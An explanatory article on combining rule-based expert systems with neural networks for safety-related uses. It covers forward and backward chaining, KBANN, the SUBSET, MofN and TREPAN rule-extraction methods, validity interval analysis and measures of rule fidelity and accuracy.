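# Combining rules and neural networks in expert systems and decision-making for safety-related uses

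## Background: expert systems, neural networks and decisions where safety is at stake

An expert system is a computer program that applies a store of explicit knowledge, usually if-then rules, to the facts of a case. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units and learns its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. A symbolic-neural hybrid combines a network with something people can read, such as rules, logic, a decision tree or a decision model. Recent authors mostly call this field neurosymbolic AI.

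Engineers have tried combining rules and neural networks in flight control, gas turbines, medicine, aircraft collision avoidance and railway signalling. All of these involve safety-related systems, whose failure could contribute to injury, death or serious damage. The combination is attractive because neural networks can handle noisy measurements that nobody can describe in rules, while safety engineers can inspect rules in a way that they cannot inspect a few thousand numerical weights. Whether a given system keeps both advantages depends on how it connects the rules and the network.

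### Rules and the engine that runs them

Suppose that a plant has a vessel with a cooling pump, and that an engineer writes four rules for it:

1. IF the temperature is above 70 degrees THEN the vessel is overheating.
2. IF the temperature is above 60 degrees AND rising THEN the vessel is overheating.
3. IF the vessel is overheating THEN the alarm is on.
4. IF the vessel is overheating AND the coolant flow is low THEN start the standby pump.

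The first three rules split up a one-line alarm rule from *Hybrid Neural Systems* by McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999), a survey of early hybrids. Together the four rules form a rule base. A working memory holds the current facts: the temperature is 65 degrees and rising, and the coolant flow is low. The inference engine is the part of the program that decides which rules apply and draws the conclusions. It can work in two directions.

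Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine compares them with the IF parts of the rules and finds that rule 2 matches, so it adds "the vessel is overheating" to the working memory. This fact makes rules 3 and 4 match. The engine switches the alarm on, concludes that the standby pump should start, and stops because no rule can add a new fact.

Backward chaining starts from a question, here whether the standby pump should start. Only rule 4 has that conclusion, so its two conditions become subgoals. The engine checks for overheating with rule 1, which fails at 65 degrees, and then with rule 2, which succeeds. If the working memory held no flow reading, the engine would prompt the operator for one at this point. It never evaluates rule 3, because the alarm does not affect whether the pump should start.

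Backward chaining often works well where there are many more facts than possible conclusions, according to *Control structures for rule-based systems*. Medicine is such a case. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infectious diseases, chained backward through a rule base that grew to about 500 rules, as van Melle describes in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. When the rules could not supply a value, the program asked the physician, and if the physician had no answer, it ignored the rule that needed the value. The physician could reply to a question with WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Repeating WHY showed goals further up the chain, and typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion.

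A reactor accident calls for forward chaining instead, since data arrive continuously and time is short. EXPRIME, an experimental program for diagnosing loss of coolant in nuclear reactors, kept a running record of the last 30 minutes of plant data until a major alarm triggered the inference. Tye and Amrouni, in *EXPRIME An Expert System to Analyse Primary Heat Transport System Accidents*, explain that they chose forward chaining without subgoals because it responds much faster, although it required them to order the rules more carefully.

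### One unit of a network

A network has no rules to chain. Each of its units computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each input x has a weight w that sets how strongly it raises or lowers the total. The bias b shifts the total up or down, which sets how large the weighted sum of the inputs must be for the unit to switch on. The activation function f turns the total into the output y. In the simplest case, f is a step function that gives 1 when the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks that learn by small corrections use a smooth curve instead, such as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a total z, so that a slight change in a weight produces a slight change in the output.

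A single unit can implement the first three plant rules. Its input x₁ is 1 when the temperature is above 60 degrees, x₂ is 1 when the temperature is rising, and x₃ is 1 when it is above 70; otherwise each is 0. Every input has a weight of 1, and the bias is −1.5. At 65 degrees and rising, the total is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the alarm is on. At 65 and falling, the total is −0.5, so the alarm is off. Above 70 degrees, x₁ and x₃ are both 1, so the alarm is on whether or not the temperature is rising.

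This unit is readable only because its inputs have names and a person chose its weights. Training normally starts from random weights and adjusts them, example by example, to reduce the errors in the output. A network also has further layers between the sensors and the answer, in which each unit's inputs are the outputs of other units. What the network has learned is then spread over all the weights, and McGarry and colleagues point out that no particular unit need correspond to any concept. In their example, a network recognises every aircraft type built in Europe, but nobody can cut out the part that recognises the French ones. Similarly, an engineer can raise the upper alarm limit from 70 to 75 degrees by editing one number in rule 1, but a trained network usually has no single number that sets the limit.

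### What each side lacks

Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, calls building the knowledge base the most difficult and expensive part of making an expert system, and for some problems there is no expert to supply readable rules.

The rules also fail in situations their author did not foresee, a weakness usually called brittleness. None of the four plant rules covers a vessel at 65 degrees and falling, or one at 55 and rising. In both cases the alarm stays off, and the rule base does not show whether the engineer judged those states safe or never thought of them. The engineer can add rules for them, and then for the states those rules miss, but McGarry and colleagues doubt that any rule base outside small, restricted applications will ever be complete enough.

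Neural networks lose accuracy more gradually than rule-based systems when readings are noisy or missing. But they are opaque, so even when a network is right on every test, engineers may have no reason to expect it to be right on the next case. This makes it harder to argue in advance that a plant is safe, and helps explain why some safety standards restrict the use of AI.

Gallant tried to combine the strengths of expert systems and neural networks. The test case was a fictional plant that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. It has eight instruments that give false readings between 5% and 25% of the time, and nine possible diagnoses, including no fault. Anyone writing a rule for a hydrogen fault by hand would have to decide whether it requires a bad reading on one hydrogen gauge or both, how certain the conclusion should be, and how to treat the other readings that the fault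 disturbs. Gallant instead listed how each fault would affect perfect instruments, corrupted the readings at random at each instrument's error rate, and trained a network on the results for 10,000 rounds, which took about a minute.

The resulting knowledge base was a table of 81 integers. It scored about 810 out of 1,000 on new noisy cases, compared with 513 for always giving the most common answer and about 750 for a network trained on clean readings. It could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other readings fitted. Gallant doubted that anybody could build a comparable system by hand, but he reported no comparison with a hand-built one. The test cases also came from the same model of the plant as the training cases.

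An inference engine called MACIE ran this table much as an ordinary engine runs rules. It worked forward from readings to diagnoses and backward to the readings it still needed, and it justified its conclusions with IF-THEN rules even though the table contained none. In the plant alarm, for example, a temperature above 70 already brings the unit's total to 0.5, and the missing information about the trend can only raise it, so the alarm must be on. The inputs that determine the result form the IF part of a rule, which holds for every case that shares them.

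Gallant called such programs connectionist expert systems, after connectionism, the name then used for work with neural networks. Bradshaw, Fozzard and Ceci compared an expert system with a neural network on real solar flare data. Their small expert system, THEO, forecast flares as well as a skilled human forecaster, and their network, TheoNet, learned to perform as well as THEO. For this problem at least, training could replace writing rules, though it gave the forecasters a set of weights instead of rules.

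### Ways of joining the two

By the end of the 1990s, researchers had built enough hybrids to classify. McGarry and colleagues use the term "transformational" for systems that convert rules into a network or a network into rules. For example, a designer can turn the four plant rules into units and connections, then train the network on plant records to correct them. Rule extraction does the reverse, producing rules that reproduce, exactly or approximately, what a trained network does. The extraction algorithms differ considerably in how they examine the network's internal structure, and some networks have no concise equivalent in rules.

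Most hybrids were modular, with a network feeding a separate rule base or decision model. In the plant, a network might infer from the pump's vibration that a bearing is probably worn, and a rule would then combine that result with the temperature. Unified systems instead carried out all the rule-like processing with network units, but they scaled badly and had little practical effect.

Other classifications divide the field differently. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts methods by task into rule mining, rule enforcement and program synthesis. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a scale of six types and add that no single scheme is generally accepted. For safety, it matters more which part makes the decisions while the plant runs. Rules extracted from a network may replace it, or they may only describe it while the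 network still makes the decisions, in which case any mismatch between the two is a hazard. In a modular system, the rules make the decisions, but they use the symbols that the network produces.

That dependence is easy to underestimate. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system with a rule to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both lead to the same action, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and the system will still make the right decision every time in training. In an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, the same error can kill someone. The chain of rules can be inspected, but it does not show how the network arrived at the label.

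Interest in hybrids has grown again in 2025 and 2026, partly because large neural models still produce confident falsehoods. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe that industry has been building hybrids for a decade without much help from the academic field. A mature product rarely consists of one network. It surrounds its networks with ordinary program code that imposes logical requirements, and its main weakness is the lack of any guarantee about how the whole system behaves. In mathematics, hybrids already provide strong guarantees. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, uses a network to propose steps and a proof checker to verify them. A similar checker for an industrial plant would first require someone to write down what counts as safe.

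### From conclusions to actions

A conclusion such as "the pump is probably failing" does not settle what to do. Actions can be compared by their expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a pump has a 5% chance of failing, shutting it down costs 10 units either way, and keeping it running costs 1,000 units if it fails and nothing if it doesn't. Keeping it running then has an expected cost of 50 units, so shutting it down is the better choice even though the pump is very likely fine.

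Gallant's lemonade plant example blurred this distinction. Because hydrogen faults were so dangerous, the training set included them 20 times as often as their frequency warranted, and the network reported them more readily than the evidence alone justified. That may be sensible for an alarm. But if the estimated harm from each kind of error changes, the network has to be retrained, whereas a separate decision model needs only the new numbers.

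A policy assigns an action to every situation a system can be in. "Shut down above 70 degrees, otherwise carry on" is a policy, and so is "always carry on". The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Sequential Decisions*, gives the example of taking an umbrella only when the forecast is rain. A rational agent should adopt the policy with the highest expected utility.

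The choice often recurs every few seconds, and each action changes the choices that follow. A Markov decision process is a model of such repeated decisions. In the textbook's section *Decision Processes*, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward (or cost) for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past. For the vessel, the state needs the temperature's trend as well as its current value. The model then makes it possible to compare shutting down now with waiting for one more reading.

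Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property in every case covered. For example, it follows in two steps from rules 1 and 3 that the alarm is on for every temperature reading above 70, whereas testing can only try some of those readings. Such properties are notoriously hard to check for deep networks, and Chiatti and colleagues note that the available methods often need simplified assumptions or a great deal of computing. A proof also covers only what is in the specification. If the sensor sticks at 50 degrees while the vessel heats to 90, the alarm stays off even though the proof is still valid.

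### Advice and action

Rule 4 ends with "start the standby pump". A program that only shows those words to an operator is an advisory system. If the program sends the command to the motor itself, no person can catch an error before it takes effect.

Nuclear plants have long had both automatic safety systems and systems that advise operators. When a coolant pipe breaks, the reactor shuts down and emergency cooling starts automatically. *REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) describes an expert system meant to help operators diagnose and treat the accident. MYCIN and EXPRIME were also advisory.

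A program that only gives advice is not necessarily safe, even though a competent person can always reject the advice. *Response tree evaluation* reports a 1983 experiment in which 28 reactor operators had to line up a piping system to inject coolant into a simulated reactor. A computer aid designed for that task did not improve their performance. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. Few of the participants can have been reactor operators, so the figure does not transfer directly to a control room. But a designer who counts on the operator to catch the program's mistakes needs to test the two together.

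## Putting rules into a neural network and extracting them again

The four plant rules are probably about right, but suppose their author has never compared them with a year of plant records. Checking thousands of records by hand would be slow, and a network that started from random weights would not use the rules. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a way to use both the rules and the records. Its system, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), translates the rules into a network, trains the network on examples, and translates the trained network back into rules.

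### From rules to weights

KBANN gives each condition and conclusion in the rule base its own unit. It connects two units wherever a rule connects the corresponding statements, so the network's structure matches the dependencies among the rules, as *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* describes. In the plant, "above 60", "rising", "above 70" and "flow is low" become inputs, while "alarm" and "start the standby pump" become outputs. "Overheating" becomes a hidden unit between them. Because two rules lead to "overheating", KBANN also adds a unit for each rule.

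The weights then have to reproduce the logic. Suppose that each condition gets a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule requires it to be false. The unit for rule 2 should switch on only if the temperature is both above 60 and rising, so its bias must lie between 4 and 8, and 6 is the midpoint. The overheating unit should switch on if either rule 1 or rule 2 applies, so it gets a bias of 2. (Towell and Shavlik subtract the bias from the weighted sum, so a unit switches on when the sum exceeds the bias. In the formula given earlier, which adds the bias, these values would be −6 and −2.)

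KBANN also adds connections that are not in the rules, with weights close to zero. One might run from the low-flow input to the unit for rule 1. It has almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen it if the plant records show vessels overheating at moderate temperatures when the flow is low.

Training uses backpropagation, the standard method, which calculates a small correction to each weight by passing the error at the output back through the layers. Towell and Shavlik suspect that these small steps help explain their results. A program that edits rules directly must add or delete a whole condition at a time, so it may miss the best version of the rule.

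### What extraction takes for granted

After training, the weights are no longer round numbers, and the program has to turn them back into rules. Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit's output is close to either 1 or 0, so that each connection passes on either its full weight or nothing, and each unit works as an if-then rule. This assumption would fail if, for example, the overheating unit output 0.5 and so sent the pump unit 2 instead of 4. With another 4 from the low-flow input, the total would be 6, exactly the pump unit's bias, and no rule that treats overheating as true or false could describe the pump unit's behavior. Designers can make such cases rarer by using a steeper activation function.

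They also assume that training does not change what a unit means. The label "overheating" comes from the engineer's rules, and backpropagation does not use it. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined, but they expect trouble when the original rules lack a term that the problem requires, because training then adapts an existing unit to cover it. At a minimum, they write, the system should flag such rules for review. Otherwise, a plant engineer who reads "IF the vessel is overheating" cannot know that the unit now responds mainly to low flow.

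### Searching the weights with SUBSET

Consider one trained unit, A, with inputs B, C, D and E. The weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the bias is 1.5. A is on when

B + C + D − E > 1.5

An algorithm that Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET starts with the positive weights and collects every set of inputs that exceeds the bias: {B, C}, {B, D}, {C, D} and {B, C, D}. For each set, it then checks whether the negative weights could switch the unit off again. With B and C on, the total is 2, and E would lower it to 1, so the rule has to exclude E. With B, C and D all on, the total is 3, and E can only lower it to 2, so E makes no difference. This gives four rules:

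1. IF B AND C AND not E THEN A.
2. IF B AND D AND not E THEN A.
3. IF C AND D AND not E THEN A.
4. IF B AND C AND D THEN A.

As long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, these rules match the unit in all 16 cases.

The problem is that every additional connection doubles the work. Each connection can be in a set or out of it, so n connections have 2ⁿ possible sets. Twenty connections have about a million. A unit connected to 228 inputs, the number in one of the networks described below, would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸.

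Searching for rules that describe a single unit is easier than searching for rules that link the network's inputs directly to its outputs. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that the sign of a weight shows whether its input can only help or only hinder the unit, so a rule never needs to consider both possibilities. A search for rules from the network's inputs to its outputs cannot use these signs, so a rule may require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, which makes 3ⁿ combinations for n inputs.

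Every practical version of the search therefore stops early. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the first such methods in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

### Grouping the weights with MofN

The four rules for unit A have a common pattern. A weight of −1 on E has the same effect as a weight of 1 on "not E" together with a bias that is higher by 1. The condition for A then becomes

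B + C + D + (not E) > 2.5

so A is on whenever at least three of the four statements are true:

IF 3 of {B, C, D, not E} THEN A.

One rule replaces four, and the reduction is much greater for larger units. Expressing "10 of these 20 conditions" takes 184,756 ordinary AND rules. The format can still express AND as "N of N" and OR as "1 of N".

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's output was full of such patterns, and designed an algorithm called MofN to look for them directly. It treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable, and has six steps:

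1. Group each unit's connections by weight. The algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Delete the groups that do not matter. The algorithm calculates whether a group could ever decide if the total exceeds the bias. It also runs the training examples with the group's input set to zero, to see whether the unit ever switches as a result.
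4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, since the earlier steps may have moved the point at which a unit switches on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Remove the weights from the rule, unless that would take more than five separate rules.

Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with seven connections that fall into two groups, three with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. If the unit's bias is 11, one strong input plus all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2, which is enough. The weak group can never change the outcome, so step 3 deletes it, and the unit then requires at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs.

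The last step takes more work when two groups survive. Another of their examples is a unit that is on when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D and E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y and Z) > 10

Three simple rules cover it: any two from the first group, one from the first group and two from the second, or all three from the second.

The computation MofN needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, instead of exponentially. But averaging weights and deleting groups changes the network, so step 5 exactly transcribes a simplified network rather than the trained one.

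### The 1993 tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the whole cycle on two DNA problems for which biologists already had roughly correct rules. DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds: A, G, T and C.

One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the expression of a gene begins. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. The network had four inputs per nucleotide, or 228 in total. The 14 starting rules came from the biological literature and were so strict that they classified every sequence as a non-promoter, which was correct for half of them.

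The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of the DNA that a cell uses to make a protein and the parts it removes. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples at random from a set of 3,190. The 21 starting rules, taken from textbooks, classified 61% of the examples correctly, largely by labelling them "neither kind of boundary".

The researchers split the examples into ten equal parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotated until each part had served as the test set, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They compared MofN with SUBSET and with three programs that use no network. C4.5 learns a decision tree from examples alone, LINUS gives C4.5 the conclusions of the existing rules as extra inputs, and EITHER edits the existing rules until they fit the training data.

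On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those from any other method, and about as accurate as the trained network. On splice junctions, MofN did no better than C4.5 or LINUS, so going through a network improved accuracy on only one of the two problems. SUBSET did much worse on splice junctions. The figures for EITHER came from its author's thesis and covered only promoters, because the program could not handle rules containing "not".

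The MofN rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the promoter examples used in training and 93% of the splice-junction examples, compared with about 87% for SUBSET on both. They were also far shorter. SUBSET needed 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, whereas MofN extracted nine rules from a network with about 3,000 connections trained on all the promoter examples.

A biologist could learn something from the nine extracted rules. The original rules required every listed nucleotide to match, but one extracted rule accepts a match on any three of five. The network had also learned to ignore four rules about the twist of the DNA helix. EITHER also dropped these rules, so Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence about DNA rather than a quirk of their method.

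On splice junctions, the extracted rules scored slightly better than the network on new examples. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the network fitting chance patterns in its training data, and think deleting weak connections undid some of this overfitting. The same thing had happened with promoters in their earlier conference paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991). When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the network caught up with the rules, as expected if their explanation is right.

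They acknowledge that both problems suited the method. A protein attaches to a promoter if enough of several possible chemical bonds form, which is very nearly an M-of-N rule.

The biologists' rules were too strict but not misleading. Towell and Shavlik therefore tested bad rules on an artificial problem with 432 imaginary figures, in which a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six statements about it are true. They damaged the correct rule in 15 different ways before giving it to KBANN. In seven cases the network could not learn its training examples. Replacing a single necessary condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this, although a network with random starting weights learned the concept reliably from 47% of the figures. When the KBANN network did learn the concept, MofN recovered the correct rule every time. Wrong rules can therefore be worse than none, but here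 the failure was visible in training.

### Querying the network instead: TREPAN

SUBSET and MofN are decompositional methods, which extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its outputs for chosen inputs. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) also describes "eclectic" methods, which examine the network's internal units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

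Craven, a doctoral student of Shavlik's, saw several problems with extracting rules from a network's weights. MofN worked best on networks that had started out as rules. In ordinary networks, hidden units often take intermediate values, and several units may represent one concept together. The number of extracted rules also increases with the size of the network, even if the function the network computes is no more complicated. Craven's alternative, TREPAN, learns a decision tree from the network's answers, and would work just as well on any other classifier.

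TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training set with the network's answers, because the decision tree it builds should describe the network, including its mistakes. It then builds the tree from the top, choosing at each node the question that best separates the network's answers. The questions can take the M-of-N form.

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN can generate more cases and use the network to label them. Craven required at least 10,000 cases at each node, so if only 12 training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates another 9,988 that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it. To keep these cases realistic, it draws each input's values from their distribution in the training data. If the examples at a node differ significantly from those higher up, it estimates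 the distribution from that node's examples alone, which preserves some of the relationships between inputs.

The program next expands whichever node offers the most room for improvement, according to the score

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

Here, reach(N) is the share of cases that arrive at node N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 5% and matches on half scores 0.025, so it is split later. A branch ends when the network almost certainly gives all its cases the same answer, and the tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven set at 31 questions.

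Craven tested TREPAN on six classification problems, with these average results:

| Task | Network accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | Questions in TREPAN tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 9.0 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 26.2 | 87.8 |
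| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| Telephone line faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 9.5 | 35.0 |
| Party from voting record | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 11.5 | 11.2 |

The trees agreed with the networks on 89% to 97% of the test cases. They were less accurate than the networks in every task but more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data, so learning from the network's answers helped. Craven deliberately chose problems on which networks do better than trees, because otherwise there would be little reason to extract a tree from a network. Counting questions makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N question can contain many conditions. Its promoter trees had about 12 questions but more than 100 conditions, compared with seven for C4.5.

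The method works without cooperation from the people who train the network. The telephone task used groups of 20 networks, and Craven also extracted trees from an exchange-rate network and an elevator controller that others had built for their own purposes.

TREPAN's scoring formula makes it concentrate on common cases and leave rare ones until last, by which time the tree may have reached its size limit. A combination of low flow and rapidly rising temperature may occur only once in ten thousand readings but be the case that matters for safety. An engineer could generate the queries evenly across all possible inputs, an option that Craven considers, or concentrate them on the dangerous region. The tree would then need more questions to agree with the network as often on everyday cases.

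### Rules that are provably true of the network

TREPAN's tree can be wrong about inputs that TREPAN never tried, no matter how many queries it makes. Validity interval analysis, which Sebastian Thrun published in 1995, tests a proposed rule against every input the rule covers.

Craven presents it as a more powerful version of a procedure by Gallant. Like MACIE, Gallant's procedure checks that the inputs left out of a rule cannot change its conclusion. It works one layer at a time, calculating the range of outputs each unit could produce.

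Gallant's procedure can miss rules that a network always follows. For example, a small network might have one input x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that output x and 1 − x. The output unit adds them together, and the alarm is on if the total exceeds 0.5. Since the total is always 1, the alarm is always on. But the procedure uses only the range of each hidden unit, which is 0 to 1. It has to allow for both being 0 at once, so it cannot confirm that the alarm is always on.

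Thrun's method can prove the rule because it works backward as well as forward. Suppose that the alarm were off. The total would then be at most 0.5, so neither hidden unit could output more than 0.5. Since one unit outputs x and the other outputs 1 − x, x would have to be exactly 0.5. Working forward from that value, the method gets a total of 1, which turns the alarm on. This contradicts the assumption and proves the rule.

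In larger networks, the method finds the ranges by linear programming, a standard technique for calculating the largest and smallest values that a set of linear conditions allows. Linear programming also lets the method test M-of-N rules and conditions that involve several units at once, such as whether one output is greater than all the others.

The method never accepts a false rule, but it may fail to confirm a true one because it still treats the hidden units within a layer as independent of each other. To find rules to test for numerical inputs, Thrun started from a single training example and gradually widened the range of each input for as long as the proof worked. Craven considered the method perhaps the most general one available, but noted that it had no efficient way to search for rules and often produced rules that were too specific. Even a large set of proven rules explains little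 if each rule covers only a small part of the possible inputs.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows that deciding whether a given rule holds for a network is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a false rule always has a counterexample that a computer can check quickly, but confirming a true rule can take exponentially long in the worst case with any known general method. The proof converts a logic puzzle into a network and a rule that holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The result covers networks of on-off units and networks of ReLU units, which output 0 for negative totals and the total itself otherwise. Checking M-of-N rules is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary rules. Wurm believes that nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, which overlooks Thrun's work 30 years earlier.

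Worst cases need not be typical, but small networks may be easy to check, so engineers who want proven rules for a controller have a reason to keep its network small.

### What deep networks change

The first rule-extraction method appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s before interest faded. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 distinct methods. Most of these were designed for networks with three or fewer hidden layers.

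Decompositional methods scale poorly to deep networks because they have to combine rules across layers. Suppose that each unit has four rules, each with three conditions on the layer below. A unit in the second hidden layer then has 4 × 4³ = 256 rules in terms of the original inputs, since each condition can be met in four ways. A unit in the third layer has 4 × 256³, or about 67 million. Many of these would be duplicates or impossible combinations, but a program has to find and remove them. DeepRED, a 2016 method that replaces each unit with decision trees, had exponential running times of this kind, and later researchers designed a method specifically to avoid them.

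The assumptions behind MofN are also less plausible for deep networks, which usually spread each concept over many units. Even a perfectly accurate rule for a single unit may therefore mean nothing to an engineer.

For these reasons, El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider methods like TREPAN the most suitable for deep networks, but warn that they only approximate the network. Some newer versions explain only one decision at a time. They generate cases similar to the one in question and fit a small decision tree to the network's answers. Such a tree might explain why the alarm went off at 3 o'clock, but not what the network would do in a different situation.

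Work from 2025 and 2026 continues along both lines. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves sets of rules to explain black-box networks, and *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) generates explanations of deep networks with answer set programming, a form of logic programming. *Prophecy* (2025) looks inside the network, using decision trees to find patterns of active and inactive neurons that accompany a particular output. It can also connect to Marabou, a program for proving properties of networks. A rule about which neurons are active is hard for a plant engineer to interpret, but a proof of it would hold for every input that produces the pattern.

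Another option is to design the network so that nothing needs approximating. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) does this with a logic in which statements can be partly true. If p and q have truth values between 0 and 1, the value of "p and q" is p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative. For example, if "hot" is true to degree 0.9 and "rising" to degree 0.8, "hot and rising" is true to degree 0.7. A single unit can calculate this exactly. If every unit in the trained network meets a certain condition, people can read the network directly as a formula. Otherwise the formula is an approximation with a known limit on its error.

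The paper argues that KBANN and similar methods always leave some mismatch between the rules and the network. This is generally true of networks large enough to need explaining, but not of every network, because SUBSET can reproduce a small network of on-off units exactly if it runs to completion.

One can also accept the gap and discard the original network. *From MLPs to Logic*, presented by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie at a workshop in July 2026, describes a system that reverses the order of KBANN. It trains an ordinary network, fits a decision tree to the network's answers, converts the tree into rules, and builds a new network that can only apply those rules. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 measurements per case, the original network was 94% accurate. The new network, built from the tree's 14 rules, was 89% accurate.

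Removing three of the 14 rules raised the accuracy to 92%, and separately ranking the rules by their contribution led to a set of four that also reached 92%. The full set relied mostly on one rule, without which its accuracy dropped to 36%. On a larger diabetes dataset, eight rules reached 73%, compared with 77% for the original network.

Alsowail and colleagues emphasise that the new network cannot make a prediction outside its rules. That guarantee does not cover the old network, because the tree only approximates it. A hospital that used the four-rule version would give up about two percentage points of accuracy for a system its doctors could read in full.

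## Measuring the quality of extracted rules

A hospital that replaces its network with four extracted rules needs to know how often the rules are right. If it instead keeps the network and uses the rules to explain it, it also needs to know how often the two agree. Many later papers take their measures from the scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). One of its five dimensions is rule quality, which covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list completeness as a further measure.

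### Five measures

Suppose there are n test cases. For case i, let yᵢ be the true answer, Nᵢ the network's answer and Rᵢ the answer from the rules. Then

accuracy of the rules = (number of cases where Rᵢ = yᵢ) / n

fidelity = (number of cases where Rᵢ = Nᵢ) / n

Fidelity does not depend on the true answers, so rules that match all of the network's answers, including its mistakes, have a fidelity of 100%. For the same reason, engineers can measure fidelity on simulated cases, which usually cost much less than cases that an expert has diagnosed.

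Completeness is the share of cases to which some rule applies:

completeness = (number of cases that at least one rule covers) / n

The four plant rules score below 100% because they don't cover some cases, such as 55 degrees and rising. Adding "otherwise, the alarm is off" would raise the score to 100% even if no one had examined those cases.

Consistency compares the rules from several training runs. If an engineer trains the network S times and extracts rules from each version,

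consistency = (number of cases where all S rule sets give the same answer) / n

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, trained ten networks with the same settings but different random starting weights, and extracted a decision tree from each. On the task of telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, the trees in one configuration had a fidelity of 1.00 after rounding, yet all ten agreed on only 52% of the test cases. An engineer who had studied one of these trees would have known much less about the other networks than about the one it came from. This measure of consistency is strict, because ten trees that each depart from the others on a different 5% of cases would score only 50%. Consistency figures from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

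Comprehensibility has no agreed formula. Most authors count the rules and average the number of conditions per rule. For trees, Schaaf and colleagues use the average path length, which is the number of questions needed to reach an answer, averaged over all cases. This average can hide long explanations for unusual cases, which may include the dangerous ones. If 95% of cases need two questions and the other 5% need ten, the average is only 2.4.

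The vocabulary also varies between papers. Wurm calls a rule set consistent if its rules do not contradict each other, a meaning unrelated to repeated training. Some authors use "completeness" for what others call fidelity, according to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024).

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. Let a be the share of cases in which only the rules are right, and b the share in which only the network is right. The remaining cases affect both accuracies equally, so

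accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network = a − b

The rules and the network must disagree in every case that counts towards a or b, so a + b is at most 1 − fidelity. The difference between a and b cannot be larger than their sum, and therefore

|accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

For example, if a network is 95% accurate and the fidelity is 98%, the rules are between 93% and 97% accurate on the same cases. If the fidelity is 82%, the figure from NASA-funded work discussed in a later section, the two accuracies could be up to 18 points apart.

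The bound does not work in reverse, so equal accuracy does not show that the rules describe the network. Suppose the network is wrong on cases 1 to 100 out of 1,000, and the rules are wrong on cases 101 to 200. Both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 200 cases, so fidelity is only 80%.

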